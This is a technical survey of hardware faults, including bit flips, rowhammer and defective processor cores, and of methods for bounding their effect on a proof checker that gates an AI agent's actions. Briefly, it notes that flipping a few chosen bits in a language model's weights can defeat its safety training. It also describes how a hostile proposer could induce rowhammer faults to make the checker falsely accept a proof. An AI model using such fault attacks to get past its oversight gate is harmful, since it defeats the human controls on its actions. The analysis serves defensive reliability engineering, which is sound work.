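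A fault hypothesis states the number and kind of faults under which a design is correct. This theorem's hypothesis is at most one fault. If faults are independent and a run has an average of m of them, the chance of two or more is about m²/2 when m is small, or 5 × 10⁻¹³ for m = 10⁻⁶. The theorem is therefore very useful against isolated particle strikes, but not against a rowhammer attack that flips many bits or a defective core that makes the same mistake in all three copies. Walker and colleagues also assume that error-correcting hardware protects memory and that no fault can occur during a vote. The voting assumption raises von Neumann's problem of the last gate again.

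On a real processor, a vote takes several instructions, and a fault can make the processor jump to the wrong part of the program. *Reasoning about Control Flow in the Presence of Transient Faults* (Perry and Walker, 2007) describes an earlier project, fault-tolerant typed assembly language, that extended the approach to low-level instructions. The language's type system also guarantees fault tolerance, and its model allows faults in the register that tracks the program's position. But the language requires special instructions and hardware that ordinary processors lack.

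Their own method detects many wrong jumps using software alone. Suppose an agent's checker rejects a proof, and the program should jump to a block of code labeled "reject". Before jumping, the program writes that block's address in a reserved register. If a fault sends it to the block labeled "act" instead, that block compares its own address with the one in the register and, because they differ, starts recovery code.

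Perry and Walker proved that a well-typed program detects every such error before it leaves the wrong block. The agent's designers would therefore have to put the command to the actuator after the comparison. The proof also assumes that a wrong jump leads either to the start of a block or to something the hardware recognizes as illegal, so it does not cover a jump into the middle of the "act" block, past the comparison.

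### A lower bound on the chance of a correct result

Some hardware designers deliberately allow occasional errors to save energy. *Verifying Quantitative Reliability for Programs That Execute on Unreliable Hardware* (Carbin, Misailovic and Rinard, 2013) presents Rely, a programming language for such machines. The developer specifies how reliable a result must be and lists how often each kind of operation works. Rely then tries to prove that the program meets the requirement.

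Here is a three-line example:

1. t = a − b
2. s = t × t
3. return s

Suppose every arithmetic operation, and every read from memory, is correct with probability r = 1 − 10⁻⁷, while writes never fail. Rely works backwards from the result. Line 3 reads s, which contributes a factor of r. Line 2 reads t twice and multiplies, contributing r³. Line 1 reads a and b and subtracts, contributing another r³. Therefore

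probability of a correct result ≥ r⁷ × R(a, b)

where R(a, b) is the probability that a and b are both correct at the start. Since r⁷ is about 0.9999993, Rely would accept a requirement of 0.999999 × R(a, b) but reject one of 0.9999999 × R(a, b).

Carbin and colleagues applied this method to the part of a video encoder that searches 20 blocks of pixels for the one most similar to a given block. The search involves about 51,000 unreliable operations, and Rely proved that the search's answer is correct with probability at least 0.9948 if its inputs are correct. The true probability may be higher, because Rely counts only runs without errors, and a run with an error can still give the correct answer.

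Rely multiplies probabilities as if errors were independent, but that assumption barely affects its bounds. The chance of at least one error among the seven operations is at most 7 × 10⁻⁷ even if errors tend to occur together. Voting depends much more on independence. The 3η² in von Neumann's formula comes from multiplying the chances that two copies are wrong. If the copies always fail together, the error rate is η even with a perfect voter.

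The error rates Rely uses are for deliberately unreliable hardware, and a proof checker would need far lower ones. For example, con-leche's 100-second check of Mathlib on eight threads takes about 2.4 × 10¹² processor cycles at 3 GHz. At one operation per cycle, an error-free run with probability 1 − 10⁻⁹ would require an error rate of about 4 × 10⁻²² per operation. This is stricter than necessary, since most errors would not cause a false acceptance.

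Rely also assumes that the hardware carries out some operations perfectly, including fetching instructions, choosing where to jump, and checking array bounds. If a loop has no fixed limit on its number of passes, Rely's lower bound on reliability is zero for any value that depends on unreliable operations from one pass to the next.

### Proofs under a rowhammer model

Rely's method does not suit rowhammer, which has no fixed error rate. *Verifying Programs Under Custom Application-Specific Execution Models* (Boston, Gong and Carbin, 2018) presents Leto, a system in which developers specify the possible faults and then prove properties of programs under them. In the paper's rowhammer model, each write to vulnerable memory may store either the right value or one that is too large by more than a fixed margin. The model contains no probabilities, so a proof has to cover every choice an attacker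 could make within it.

They used it to verify a program that multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. The proof shows that each entry of the result is either correct or larger than any correct product could be, so a simple range check can find every corrupted entry. For example, suppose correct products are always below 1,000 and a corrupted entry is always too large by more than 1,000. A fault could change 240 to 1,241 or more, which the check would catch, but it could not change 240 to 241.

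The model leaves out small changes and decreases in value, both of which real rowhammer flips can cause. In the example, only the list of results is in vulnerable memory, while the inputs and the loop counter are safe. So the theorem is a good example of how to reason about an attacker, but it does not show that the program is safe on a vulnerable chip.

Boston and colleagues also verified self-correcting programs, such as the Jacobi method, which solves a set of equations by repeatedly improving an estimate. If a fault corrupts the estimate, the method can recover by running extra rounds, and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the size of the error. A proof checker cannot recover this way, because the agent may already have acted on a false acceptance.

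*FastFlip* (Joshi, Singh and colleagues, 2024) combines mathematical bounds with simulated faults. It flips bits in each section of a program, then calculates how much later sections could magnify the error. In a program that decomposes a 16-by-16 matrix, an error from the first section can grow by a factor of about 4,175, while errors from the last few sections do not grow. Developers can use such results to decide which instructions to duplicate. The analysis applies only to the simulated inputs and assumes one bit flip per run.

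| Work | Faults allowed | What the proof guarantees | What must work perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker and colleagues | One changed value | The same output, if the copies agree without faults | Memory and votes |
| Perry and Walker | One fault, which may cause a jump to the start of a wrong block | Detection before the program leaves that block | Detection of illegal instructions |
| Carbin and colleagues | Errors at known rates in arithmetic and memory | A minimum probability of a correct result | Instruction fetching, jumps and bounds checks |
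| Boston and colleagues, rowhammer model | Any number of large errors in chosen memory | Every corrupted entry is too large to be correct | All other memory, and arithmetic |

### Checking a large computer with a small one

Checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. One of Carbin and colleagues' examples is a search for a number x at which a function f is zero. An unreliable program finds a candidate x through repeated approximation, and a checker calculates f(x) once to see whether it is close enough to zero. If it isn't, a reliable program repeats the search.

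Most computations have no such obvious check. Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991), in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*, found a general way to check them. A large computer supplies its answer along with a specially encoded record of its work, and a small, reliable computer reads the record at a few random places. The large computer can have faulty software and untested hardware, because the small one will very probably detect a wrong answer.

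If one step in a million is wrong in an ordinary record, checking 100 random steps finds the mistake only once in 10,000 attempts. The encoding spreads the effect of any mistake over almost the entire record, so a few samples are enough.

A small example with polynomials shows how. Suppose the large computer starts with 1 and doubles it three times, getting 1, 2, 4 and 8. All arithmetic is modulo 101, which means that numbers wrap around at 101 as hours do at 12. There is exactly one polynomial P of degree at most 3 that takes these four values at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4. The computer calculates P for all 101 possible values of x and stores the results as its record. The three doublings are correct if

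P(x + 1) − 2P(x) = 0 for x = 1, 2 and 3

A polynomial of degree at most 3 that is zero at these three points must be a constant multiple of (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3). The large computer therefore also supplies the constant c, which is 84 here. The small computer picks a random x, looks up two values of P, and checks whether

P(x + 1) − 2P(x) = c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

Suppose the large computer makes a mistake in the second doubling and gets 1, 2, 5 and 10. Whatever value it gives for c, the two sides differ at x = 2. Their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 3, so it can be zero at no more than 3 of the 101 points. A single random test misses the mistake at most 3% of the time, and two independent tests miss it less than 0.1% of the time. For a million doublings, with arithmetic modulo a prime near 10¹², one test would miss a mistake at most about one time in a million.

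The small computer must also check that the stored values come from a polynomial of low degree. Otherwise the large computer could fill the record with unrelated numbers chosen to pass the test. In this example, the small computer can read five values and check that the cubic through four of them gives the fifth. A long computation in this form would require reading too many values, so Babai and colleagues used polynomials in several variables, which can encode long records with a low degree.

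With their method, checking time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the computation's length. The input must be encoded with an error-correcting code, because a checker that reads only a few places could otherwise miss a change to one bit. The large computer does the extra work of producing the encoded record.

Later researchers developed other ways to check a computation without repeating it. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) describes how a server can prove to a client that its result is correct by answering a series of questions. The client's work is nearly proportional to the length of the input. Micali's *Computationally Sound Proofs* shows how to give any computation a short certificate of correctness. False certificates can exist, but finding one would take an impractical amount of computing.

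For a proof-gated agent, the computation being verified could be the proof check itself. The proposer's large computer would run the proof checker and supply an encoded record showing that it accepted the proof. A small computer would sample that record before allowing the action. Because the small computer does so little work, its designers could give up speed to make it very reliable, perhaps by using a simple verified processor like Silver.

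The small computer's random choices must be unpredictable, and the large computer must not be able to change the record after learning them. If a faulty random number generator always picks the same place, a malicious proposer could prepare a record that passes there and is wrong elsewhere. The small computer could also read the record correctly but send the wrong verdict. If the samples miss a false record with probability 10⁻¹², but the gate that sends the verdict wrongly outputs "accept" with probability 10⁻⁹, the chance of accepting a false record is about 10⁻⁹, and more samples will not noticeably reduce it.

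## Laboratory experiments with random and induced faults

A bound like Rely's depends on an error rate, and a theorem about surviving a single fault is useful only if faults rarely occur together. Experimenters study both by inducing faults, since natural ones are too rare to wait for. At 50 FIT per chip, a laboratory watching 100 chips would see about one failure every 23 years.

Some experiments imitate random faults such as particle strikes. Others study rowhammer, in which a program's own memory accesses cause the faults.

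### Neutron beams

Many soft errors at ground level come from neutrons, which cosmic rays produce when they hit the atmosphere. A neutron that strikes a silicon nucleus in a chip can release charged fragments, whose charge can flip a stored bit. A beam facility can supply neutrons of similar energies at about a billion times the natural rate.

*Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) describes a test at the ChipIR beamline in England. The tested circuit imitates a network of nerve cells and runs on an FPGA that tolerates radiation well because it keeps its configuration in flash memory. The experimenters positioned the board so that the beam, which was 10 centimeters square, missed most of the board's other critical parts. They also tripled the circuits that communicate with the outside so that a single hit there would not end the run. These precautions narrow what the test measures, so a product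 that used the same chip without tripled communication circuits could fail more often than the test suggests.

*From Routing Delay Shifts to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) used two boards of the same type, one in the beam and one outside it to supervise. It classified each data transfer inside the chip as correct, unavailable, detectably wrong, or silently corrupted. These categories also apply to a proof checker. If the checker stops or reports an error, the agent takes its fallback action, so only silent corruption can lead to a false acceptance.

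To turn a beam result into a failure rate, experimenters divide the number of errors by the fluence, which is the number of neutrons that passed through each square centimeter. The result, called the cross-section, is the area of an imaginary target that causes an error whenever a neutron hits it. Then

rate in FIT = cross-section × natural neutrons per cm² per hour × 10⁹

The usual reference for the natural flux is New York City at sea level, with about 13 energetic neutrons per square centimeter per hour. Suppose a chip gives 100 wrong results during a fluence of 10¹¹ neutrons per square centimeter. Its cross-section is then 10⁻⁹ cm², and its error rate at the New York flux is 13 FIT. A beam of five million neutrons per square centimeter per second delivers this fluence in less than six hours, while the natural flux in New York would take about 880,000 years.

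A count of 100 random events has a standard error of about 10, so this estimate has an uncertainty of roughly 10%. If the same test produced no errors, the experimenters could conclude only that the true average was below about three errors, with 95% confidence, which corresponds to 0.39 FIT. This limit would apply only to neutron-induced errors in the program that ran during the test. A beam test cannot predict how often wear or a manufacturing flaw will make a chip miscalculate.

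### Flipping bits with software

A cheaper method is to let software flip the bits. Skeggs (2021), in *Current Research*, describes a simple version for testing spacecraft programs, which uses an emulator, a program that imitates a whole computer:

1. Choose a random time for the next fault, assuming a constant chance of a flip in each unit of time.
2. Run the emulated computer until that time.
3. Pick a random register or memory location and flip one random bit in it.
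4. Let the program continue, and repeat.

Joshi and colleagues distinguish five outcomes of a flip. It may be masked, meaning it has no effect on the output. It may crash the program or make it run far too long. It may make the output wrong in a way that a simple test can detect, such as a number outside the possible range, or wrong with no sign of trouble. They also separate silent errors that are small enough to tolerate from those that are not. That distinction is useful for the brightness of a pixel but not for a checker's verdict, because a yes-or-no answer can't be slightly wrong.

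A calculation can mask a flip by discarding the affected bit. For example, if a program shifts a number four places to the right, discarding the last four bits, an earlier flip in any of those bits does no harm. *BEC* (2024) presents a tool that traces such effects bit by bit without running the program. Experimenters using it needed 14% fewer injections on average, and up to 30% fewer, than with an analysis of whole values. The tool also made programs about 5% less vulnerable on average by reordering instructions so that vulnerable bits spend less time in registers.

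Fault injection measures the share of bit flips that do harm, but the rate at which flips occur has to come from another source. It reaches only the registers and memory that software can access, so it misses many of the storage elements inside a processor. Most experiments flip one bit at a time, although a single particle can upset several neighboring cells. Sangchoolie, Pattabiraman and Karlsson (2021) developed a systematic way to inject several flips, to test whether they cause silent corruption more often than single flips do.

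### How many flips do harm?

The share of faults that cause harm varies greatly. Shen, Heiser and Elphinstone (2019), in *Fault Tolerance Through Redundant Execution on COTS Multicores*, tested a database server and a program that computes a file's MD5 hash, a 128-bit number meant to change completely if any bit of the file changes. Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *LM-Fix*, flipped bits in the weights of a language model with three billion parameters, then gave the model a fixed input of about 200 tokens and compared its last layer's output with a stored copy.

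| Experiment | Where the flips were | Flips | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database server, Intel processor | Memory | 60,000 | 3.8% led to an observed error, including 1.7% that corrupted data |
| Database server, Arm processor | Memory | 243,000 | 0.4% led to an observed error, including 0.3% that corrupted data |
| File hash, Intel processor | Registers | 2,872 | 56% gave a wrong hash and 31% a crash |
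| Language model | Weights | 500,000 | Over 97% changed the last layer's output |

The first three rows come from unprotected systems tested by Shen and colleagues. The researchers let flips build up in the server's memory until they observed an error, so the 3.8% means one observed error for every 26 flips. An isolated flip might cause harm slightly less often.

Much of a server's memory holds data that no program reads for a long time, while a program uses its registers constantly. The hash program is also an extreme case, because almost any change to its data changes the answer. In the language model, every weight contributes to the result, and the test counted even the smallest numerical difference in the last-layer output, which does not always change the word the model chooses.

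The share of faults that are masked depends on the chip, the program, and what counts as the program's output, so a result for a database does not carry over to a proof checker.

### Running seL4 in duplicate

Shen and colleagues tested whether seL4 could protect itself against hardware faults by running in two or three copies. Each copy, or replica, contains the kernel, the device drivers and the applications, and runs on its own processor core with its own part of memory. There is only one network card, so only the primary replica reads and writes device registers, and it passes the input to the others.

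Each replica keeps a short signature, made from a count of events and a checksum, because comparing the replicas' entire memories would take too long. The checksum covers changes to important kernel data, the arguments of system calls (an application's requests to the kernel), and any output that the drivers add. The replicas regularly wait for each other and compare signatures. If the signatures differ, or a replica fails to arrive in time, the system detects an error.

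When two replicas differ, the only safe response is to stop, because there is no way to tell which one is wrong. Three replicas can vote out one with a bad signature and continue as two. This switch took less than 3 milliseconds in the tests. If the replicas disagree about which of them is faulty, the system halts.

The design has two versions. The loosely coupled version synchronizes replicas at system calls. It does not work for programs whose results depend on exactly when the processor switches between tasks, because healthy replicas could disagree. The closely coupled version synchronizes replicas at exactly the same instruction, so it can run such programs, but it is slower.

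The researchers had no access to a suitable radiation source, so they flipped bits with software. They also ran the Arm processor 9% faster than its maximum rated speed, which causes real faults in parts of the chip that software cannot reach. The table shows how many errors the system failed to catch before they had visible consequences. Without replication, every observed error counts as uncaught, including crashes.

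| Test | One copy | Two replicas | Three replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory flips, Intel | 2,297 of 2,297 | 19 of 2,340 | 22 of 2,340 |
| Memory flips, Arm | 1,000 of 1,000 | 4 of 1,000 | 1 of 1,000 |
| Memory flips, Arm, with network output left out of the signature | | 394 of 1,000 | 309 of 1,000 |
| Register flips, Intel, closely coupled | 2,500 of 2,500 | 0 of 2,500 | Not tested |
| Excessive speed, Arm | 1,000 of 1,000 | 25 of 1,000 | 24 of 1,000 |

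(All the replicated systems are loosely coupled except in the fourth row.)

Replication caught about 99% of the errors from memory flips on Intel and more on Arm, but only when the signature included the data the server was about to send. When the researchers left that data out, more than 30% of errors went undetected. In a proof-gated agent, the corresponding data is the command to the actuator. If the replicas' signatures left out the command, replication would give much less protection than one would expect from the number of replicas.

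Most of the remaining errors came from memory that the replicas share or that only the primary uses. A flip can corrupt incoming data before the primary copies it to the other replicas, so they all agree on the wrong value. It can also corrupt outgoing data in a network buffer after the vote, just as a fault in von Neumann's last gate can corrupt a redundant circuit's output.

Skeggs suggests splitting the last step between two programs. Both vote on the replicas' outputs, but one writes the message and the other computes its checksum. If a fault causes an error in either program, the checksum does not match and the receiving device rejects the message. Skeggs had not yet built this, and it works only if the receiving device is reliable.

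Some results of the experiment also directly violated a theorem's conclusion. seL4's proof shows that on working hardware the kernel never causes an exception, the processor's signal that an instruction cannot proceed normally. In the replicated Intel tests, the kernel caused eight. Shen and colleagues examined three and traced two to flipped bits in the kernel's own instructions. The kernel halts when it causes an exception, so these errors did no further harm.

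The perfect detection rate for register flips warrants some caution. None of the 2,500 errors escaped detection, but the true share that escape could still be as high as about 0.12%, at 95% confidence. The researchers also flipped bits only in the registers of the primary's application, never in two replicas at once. The hash program also makes errors easy to notice.

Running the processor too fast was a harsher test because it can cause several faults within a short time. About 2.5% of errors (49) escaped, but none corrupted the database's answers. In six cases the computer restarted, and in the other 43 it stopped responding. A watchdog, a separate timer that resets a computer when it stops responding, can deal with both. An agent that does nothing while its computer is unresponsive or restarting would be safe in these cases, unless doing nothing is dangerous.

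The loosely coupled database lost 21 to 26% of its speed with two replicas and 27 to 32% with three. The closely coupled one lost about half. Inside a virtual machine, closely coupled scientific programs took 2.3 times as long on average, and one took 12 times as long. Loose coupling slowed pure calculation with few system calls by less than 1%. Checking a proof is mostly calculation, so replication might slow it little too, although replicas compete for memory. With two replicas on the Intel machine, each could copy data at only about half the normal rate.

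Shen and colleagues note that radiation-hardened processors are far more expensive. They estimated that three replicas on a $200 Arm board would deliver at least five times as much computing per watt as a widely used space processor costing about $200,000, though the space processor tolerates stronger radiation and a wider range of temperatures. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Trustworthy COTS Hardware*, their research group has ended the project for now but is willing to revive it if there is commercial interest.

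### The missing experiment on proof checkers

None of these programs gives a verdict that someone will act on. A search found no fault-injection studies of proof checkers or of SAT solvers, which decide whether a logical formula can be made true. *[SAT] UNSAT proofs* (2022), a programmer's blog post, mentions bit flips in memory as one reason to check a solver's answer with a separate program, but contains no measurements.

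The missing number is the share of errors that turn a rejection into an acceptance. Call it a. If hardware errors occur at a rate λ while the checker is working on invalid proofs, then

rate of false acceptance = a × λ

Suppose λ is 50 FIT. If a is 1%, the rate of false acceptance is 0.5 FIT, and ten thousand checkers working on invalid proofs all year would have about a 4% chance of accepting at least one. If a is one in a million, the chance is about one in 200,000. Designers who don't know a can use 50 FIT as an upper limit, because a cannot be greater than 1, but that limit may be thousands of times too high. They might then pay for protection that the checker doesn't need, or give up on a design that is safe enough.

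*An experimental study of security vulnerabilities caused by errors* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2001) reports the closest existing experiment. The researchers flipped single bits in the parts of FTP and SSH servers that decide whether to admit a user. Of the errors that took effect, 1 to 2% compromised security.

The x86 instruction encoding helps to explain this. The short form of "jump if equal" begins with the byte 01110100, and "jump if not equal" begins with 01110101. Flipping the last bit reverses the decision, so the program admits a user exactly when the password is wrong. A proof checker running on such a processor ends many of its tests with the same kind of instruction.

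The 1 to 2% figure is probably too high for a random flip, because Xu and colleagues targeted the login code, which made up only 2 to 8% of each program. However, a proof checker may make billions of decisions, compared with a few in a login check. Reversing one decision in a checker may have no effect if the proof step was valid anyway, or may make the checker reject a later step. Nobody can determine the net effect of these differences by argument alone.

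An experimenter would give a checker a proof with one wrong step, flip a random bit at a random moment, record the verdict, and start again from a clean copy. If the checker accepted the proof in none of 300,000 runs, a would be below one in 100,000 for that proof and that kind of fault, with 95% confidence. Random sampling is more practical than testing every instruction, which Joshi and colleagues report takes thousands of processor-core hours even for small programs.

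The results would also depend on which invalid proofs were used. A single bit flip is unlikely to make the checker accept a nonsensical proof, because such a proof fails many tests. The checker is more likely to accept a proof that fails only one test, and a hostile proposer could submit proofs of that kind.

### How rowhammer flips bits

Each row of a memory chip has a wire, called a wordline, that connects the row's capacitors to the reading circuits when the wire's voltage rises. Switching the wire on and off slightly disturbs nearby cells. *HARE* (Bostancı, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) draws on the explanation that defects in the silicon hold electrons near the wire and release them when the wire switches off, and electric fields can carry some of these electrons into a neighboring cell. The cell's charge changes a little each time, until the next refresh restores it.

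In the first systematic study, published in 2014, Kim and colleagues tested 129 memory modules from three manufacturers and produced bit flips in 110, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. The weakest module needed about 139,000 accesses to produce a flip. That minimum has since fallen by more than a factor of ten. Bostancı and colleagues tested 180 newer DDR4 chips and found that bits in some rows flipped after a few thousand activations.

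The problem affects several types of memory. Bostancı and colleagues also measured thresholds in ten chips of HBM2, the stacked memory used beside graphics processors and AI accelerators. Tahmasivand and colleagues cite experimental attacks on graphics memory that needed about 30 hours per memory bank to produce one useful flip. DDR5, the successor to DDR4, corrects single flips inside the chip, but in 2025 researchers from ETH Zurich and Google reported flips in all 15 modules they tested, which came from a single manufacturer.

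Error-correcting memory makes attacks harder but not impossible. Tahmasivand and colleagues cite one that bypassed it, and note that finding suitable bits in such memory can take days.

Manufacturers' main defense is to refresh the neighbors of a heavily used row before they flip. DDR4 chips often contain undisclosed circuits that try to identify such rows. Under a newer industry standard, PRAC, the chip counts the activations of every row. A simpler method, PARA, needs no counters. Each time a row is activated, PARA refreshes its neighbors with a small probability p, so the chance that T activations pass without any refresh is

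(1 − p)ᵀ

With p = 0.1% and a threshold of 50,000 activations, the probability of failure is about 2 × 10⁻²². If the threshold falls to 4,000, that probability rises to about 1.8%, and p has to increase to about 1.2% to restore the original protection. The memory then performs about twelve times as many extra refreshes. Assuming a lower threshold makes both PRAC and PARA safer but somewhat slower, and designers have to know how low the threshold should be.

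### From measured thresholds to a chance of failure

Read-disturbance thresholds are hard to measure because they change. Olgun, Bostanci and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Framework for Quantifying DRAM Read-Disturbance-Induced System Failure Probability (QRD)*, tested 317,985 rows in 212 DDR4 chips, measuring each row 1,000 times. In every bank, the lowest threshold varied between measurements. In one bank, it was 8,250 in one measurement and 7,200 in another. In the bank where it varied most, its smallest value was 21% below its largest.

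Testing every row once and then monitoring the weakest does not solve the problem either. One row had the lowest threshold in its bank in 498 measurements, but in another measurement 212 rows had lower thresholds. A 21% safety margin would have prevented every flip in the study, but Olgun and colleagues warn that other chips may need more.

They therefore accept that some flips will occur and calculate how often error correction will fail. Their model has three inputs:

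- the number of flips that appear in one epoch, meaning one pass of heavy use over every row in a bank, which takes about four minutes
- the rate at which new vulnerable locations appear
- the size of a protected word, which has 128 bits of data and 8 check bits and can recover from one flip but not two

For one module, the measurements showed up to five flips per epoch and 12 new locations per thousand epochs. The model places the locations at random in the chip and picks flips from among them. The hardware scrubs the memory every thousand epochs, or about 65 hours, by reading through it and correcting the errors it finds. An uncorrectable error occurs if two flips land in the same word between scrubs.

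This resembles the problem of how likely two people in a group are to share a birthday. If m flipped bits are scattered at random over W words, then for small probabilities

chance that two share a word ≈ m(m − 1) / 2W

A 16-gigabit chip has about 134 million words. With 60 flipped bits, the chance that two fall in the same word is about one in 76,000, and with 600 it is about one in 750. Ten times as many flips make such a collision about a hundred times as likely, which is why frequent scrubbing helps so much. The full model must also track the growing number of vulnerable locations, so Olgun and colleagues estimated the result with 10,000 simulations.

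If the mitigation uses a threshold measured only once, the average time to an uncorrectable error is about 1.6 years for the worst module and 11.6 years for the best module for which the model predicts failure. If the system applies a large safety margin to each row after its first flip, the worst module's average rises 1,296-fold, to about 2,100 years. These averages should not be converted to FIT because the risk grows as new locations appear.

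Average time to failure also depends on test conditions. For one module, it was 12 times shorter at 80 °C than at 50 °C. For another, it varied by a factor of 26 depending on how long rows stayed open.

Bostancı and colleagues, from the same research group, built a second model with much worse results. They define the configured threshold as

configured threshold = lowest measured threshold × (1 − g)

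where g is the safety margin. A row can flip if its real threshold has drifted below the configured one. They simulated a million memory banks for up to 52 days of constant heavy use. With no safety margin, almost every bank had an uncorrectable error, after an average of 8.5 minutes. The table shows the share of banks with such an error, and how much it helps to keep re-measuring the rows during operation and lower the setting whenever a weaker row turns up.

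| Safety margin | Measured once | Measured continually |
|---|---|---|
| None | Over 99.9% | 6.2% |
| 20% | 66.8% | 0.67% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.002% |

The 8.5 minutes is about 100,000 times shorter than the 1.6 years in the other model. Bostancı and colleagues assume that flips stay in memory indefinitely, with no scrubbing, and that every row's threshold has already drifted down at the start. Their simulated program also concentrates on one row's neighbors at a time. Both models use measurements from real DDR4 chips, so the difference shows how much the estimate depends on assumptions about maintenance and workload. A designer who uses either figure has to show that the agent's computer meets that model's assumptions.

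### When a program can influence the faults

Olgun and colleagues simulate a program that goes through all the rows, and Bostancı and colleagues simulate one that chooses rows at random. Neither model represents the worst case. Bostancı and colleagues note that an adversary who always knew which rows were weakest could cause errors more often. An ordinary program that never comes near the threshold, however, might run for the life of the machine without a bit flip.

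An attacker may also be able to influence which bits flip. Tahmasivand and colleagues cite attacks in which changing 5 to 25 chosen bits of a language model's weights was enough to get around its safety training. Random flips would almost never hit such a combination. Likewise, even if only one in a million random flips in an experiment led a proof checker to a false acceptance, an attacker who could choose the bit would need only one such flip.

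A failure rate measured under random conditions is not an upper bound when a program's behavior can influence faults. A neutron test gives a sound estimate for particle strikes because neutrons arrive regardless of what the software does. Rowhammer faults, however, depend on memory accesses, and in a proof-gated agent the proposer may choose many of them.

If the proposer and the checker share memory chips, the designers need a separate argument that the proposer cannot disturb the checker's rows. seL4's isolation proof does not provide it because the proof assumes that memory changes only when something writes to it. Low FIT figures and good results from random fault injection do not provide it either. The designers could base the argument on a tested mitigation with a justified safety margin, or avoid the problem by giving the checker its own memory chips that the proposer cannot access.

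## Records from machines in service

Laboratory tests don't show how often worn or badly made chips miscalculate, so researchers have to measure that rate on machines in ordinary use. Google published a large study of memory errors in 2009, but detailed reports on processor errors didn't appear until 2021, partly because logs usually don't record a processor's miscalculations.

### Memory

Servers with error-correcting memory record the errors it corrects or detects. Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber (2009), in *DRAM Errors in the Wild*, studied errors in Google's servers over two and a half years. They found 25,000 to 70,000 errors per billion device-hours for each megabit of memory, far more than earlier reports suggested. For a one-gigabyte module, that is an average of one error every two to five hours.

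Hardly any modules were close to this average. Only about 8% had any error in a given year, and a few of those had tens of thousands. The study concluded that most errors came from lasting defects rather than particle strikes. A cell stuck at 1 can produce a new error each time a program stores a 0 there and reads it back.

Later studies therefore count faults instead of errors, so that a stuck cell counts once. A 2023 study did this for DDR4 memory from two manufacturers in a large server fleet. Beigi, Cao and colleagues corrected the study's results in *Corrigendum to: A Systematic Study of DDR4 DRAM Faults in the Field* (2024), after finding that a bug in their analysis had caused some errors in one column of a chip to be recorded as errors in two. The table gives the corrected figures.

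| | Manufacturer A | Manufacturer B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults per chip, in FIT | 72 | 96 |
| Share that were probably transient | 39% | 28% |
| Share that were intermittent | 44% | 47% |
| Share that may have been permanent | 17% | 25% |
| Faults per chip that the common ECC code cannot correct, in FIT | 17 | 23 |

At these rates, between 1.1% and 1.5% of modules with 18 chips would develop a fault each year. About 23% of the faults affected more than one bit, which is why ordinary ECC can't correct them all. A stronger code called chipkill can correct any errors from a single chip, so it would have corrected all of these faults. *Advanced Memory Device Correction (AMDC) for Servers* (Gurumurthi, 2020) describes a version from AMD that spreads 512 bits of data over 16 chips and keeps 64 check bits on two more.

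Gurumurthi also reports that DDR4 chips developed faults about 5.5 times as often as the previous generation, DDR3. That comparison comes from a company promoting its error correction, and the DDR4 data cover only 655 servers from July to November 2018. Beigi and colleagues agree that single-bit faults have become more common.

The effect of age is less clear. Manufacturer A's chips failed at a constant rate, as the FIT formula assumes, but manufacturer B's failed more often when new. Siddiqua, Sridharan and colleagues (2017) monitored one system for five years and found no sign that its memory or other devices were aging.

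### Defective cores

Processors also have lasting defects, with much less protection against them. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild et al., 2021) reported that some processor cores at Google had passed the manufacturer's tests but still occasionally computed wrong results. The paper estimated that there were a few of these "mercurial" cores per several thousand machines.

One of these cores made a mistake in AES, a standard encryption method. When the same core decrypted what it had encrypted, the two mistakes canceled out and the original text came back. On any other core, decryption produced gibberish. A program that checked its encryption by immediately decrypting the result on the same core would have missed the error, and the owner would have lost the data when the core went out of service. Google's *Silent Data Corruption*, a notice to its cloud customers, suggests encrypting on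 one processor and decrypting on another.

Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes how engineers traced missing database rows to a defective processor core. Before decompressing a file, the software calculated the file's size. On this core the result was sometimes zero, so the software treated the file as empty and skipped it. The engineers reduced the problem to a single calculation. The core gave the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, but it got 1.1⁵² right. After they made this test a routine check, it exposed more defective machines.

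The most precise rate, 3.61 defective processors in 10,000, comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested more than a million processors in 28 data centers over 32 months. They used 633 test programs from the chip manufacturer, which also confirmed each defective processor they reported.

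Engineers tested each processor when it left the factory, when it reached the data center, when they installed its final software, and regularly after that. More than 90% of the defective processors failed a test before they entered service. Most of those passed the first two rounds and failed the third. Another 0.35 in 10,000 processors passed all three rounds and failed later.

### How a defective core behaves

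A particle strike can affect any chip, and the next one will probably hit a different machine, but a defective core fails repeatedly, at times that depend on what it is doing. In a detailed study of 27 defective processors, Wang and colleagues ran tens of millions of tests.

Whether a faulty processor makes an error depends mostly on which instructions a program uses. In two of the 27 processors, every test program that used a particular arctangent instruction could produce errors, while all the other programs passed. Nineteen of the processors, including these two, had calculation faults of this kind. The other eight had faults in the circuits that keep memory consistent across cores, and only programs that ran on several cores at once could expose them.

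A program that uses a defective instruction may still run correctly. On one processor, seven test programs used a defective instruction, but only two went wrong, because they used it far more often than the others. Whether an error occurs can also depend on the data, as in Meta's 1.1⁵³ case.

Temperature mattered for defects that appeared rarely. In six of the 27 processors, the error rate grew exponentially as the core warmed up. One test on one processor failed only above 59 °C, which is within the normal range, and days of testing below that temperature produced no errors. Another core failed only when its neighbors were busy. The cores shared a cooler but no faulty part, and the neighbors' work heated the defective core. An update to the test software made one defect harder to find because the new, more efficient version produced less heat.

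Depending on the processor and the program, error rates ranged from one every 100 minutes to hundreds per minute. About half of the combinations of processor and program that failed produced more than one error a minute.

The size of the errors depended on the data type. Among errors in double-precision numbers, which scientific programs use for fractions, 99.9% changed the result by less than 0.02%. Among errors in 32-bit integers, 40% changed it by more than 100%. A proof checker works mostly with integers, memory addresses and yes-or-no tests, so it benefits little from the small size of many errors in fractions.

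The flips also tended to recur at the same bit positions, and sometimes several bits flipped at once. Fault-injection experiments that flip one randomly chosen bit therefore model a defective core poorly.

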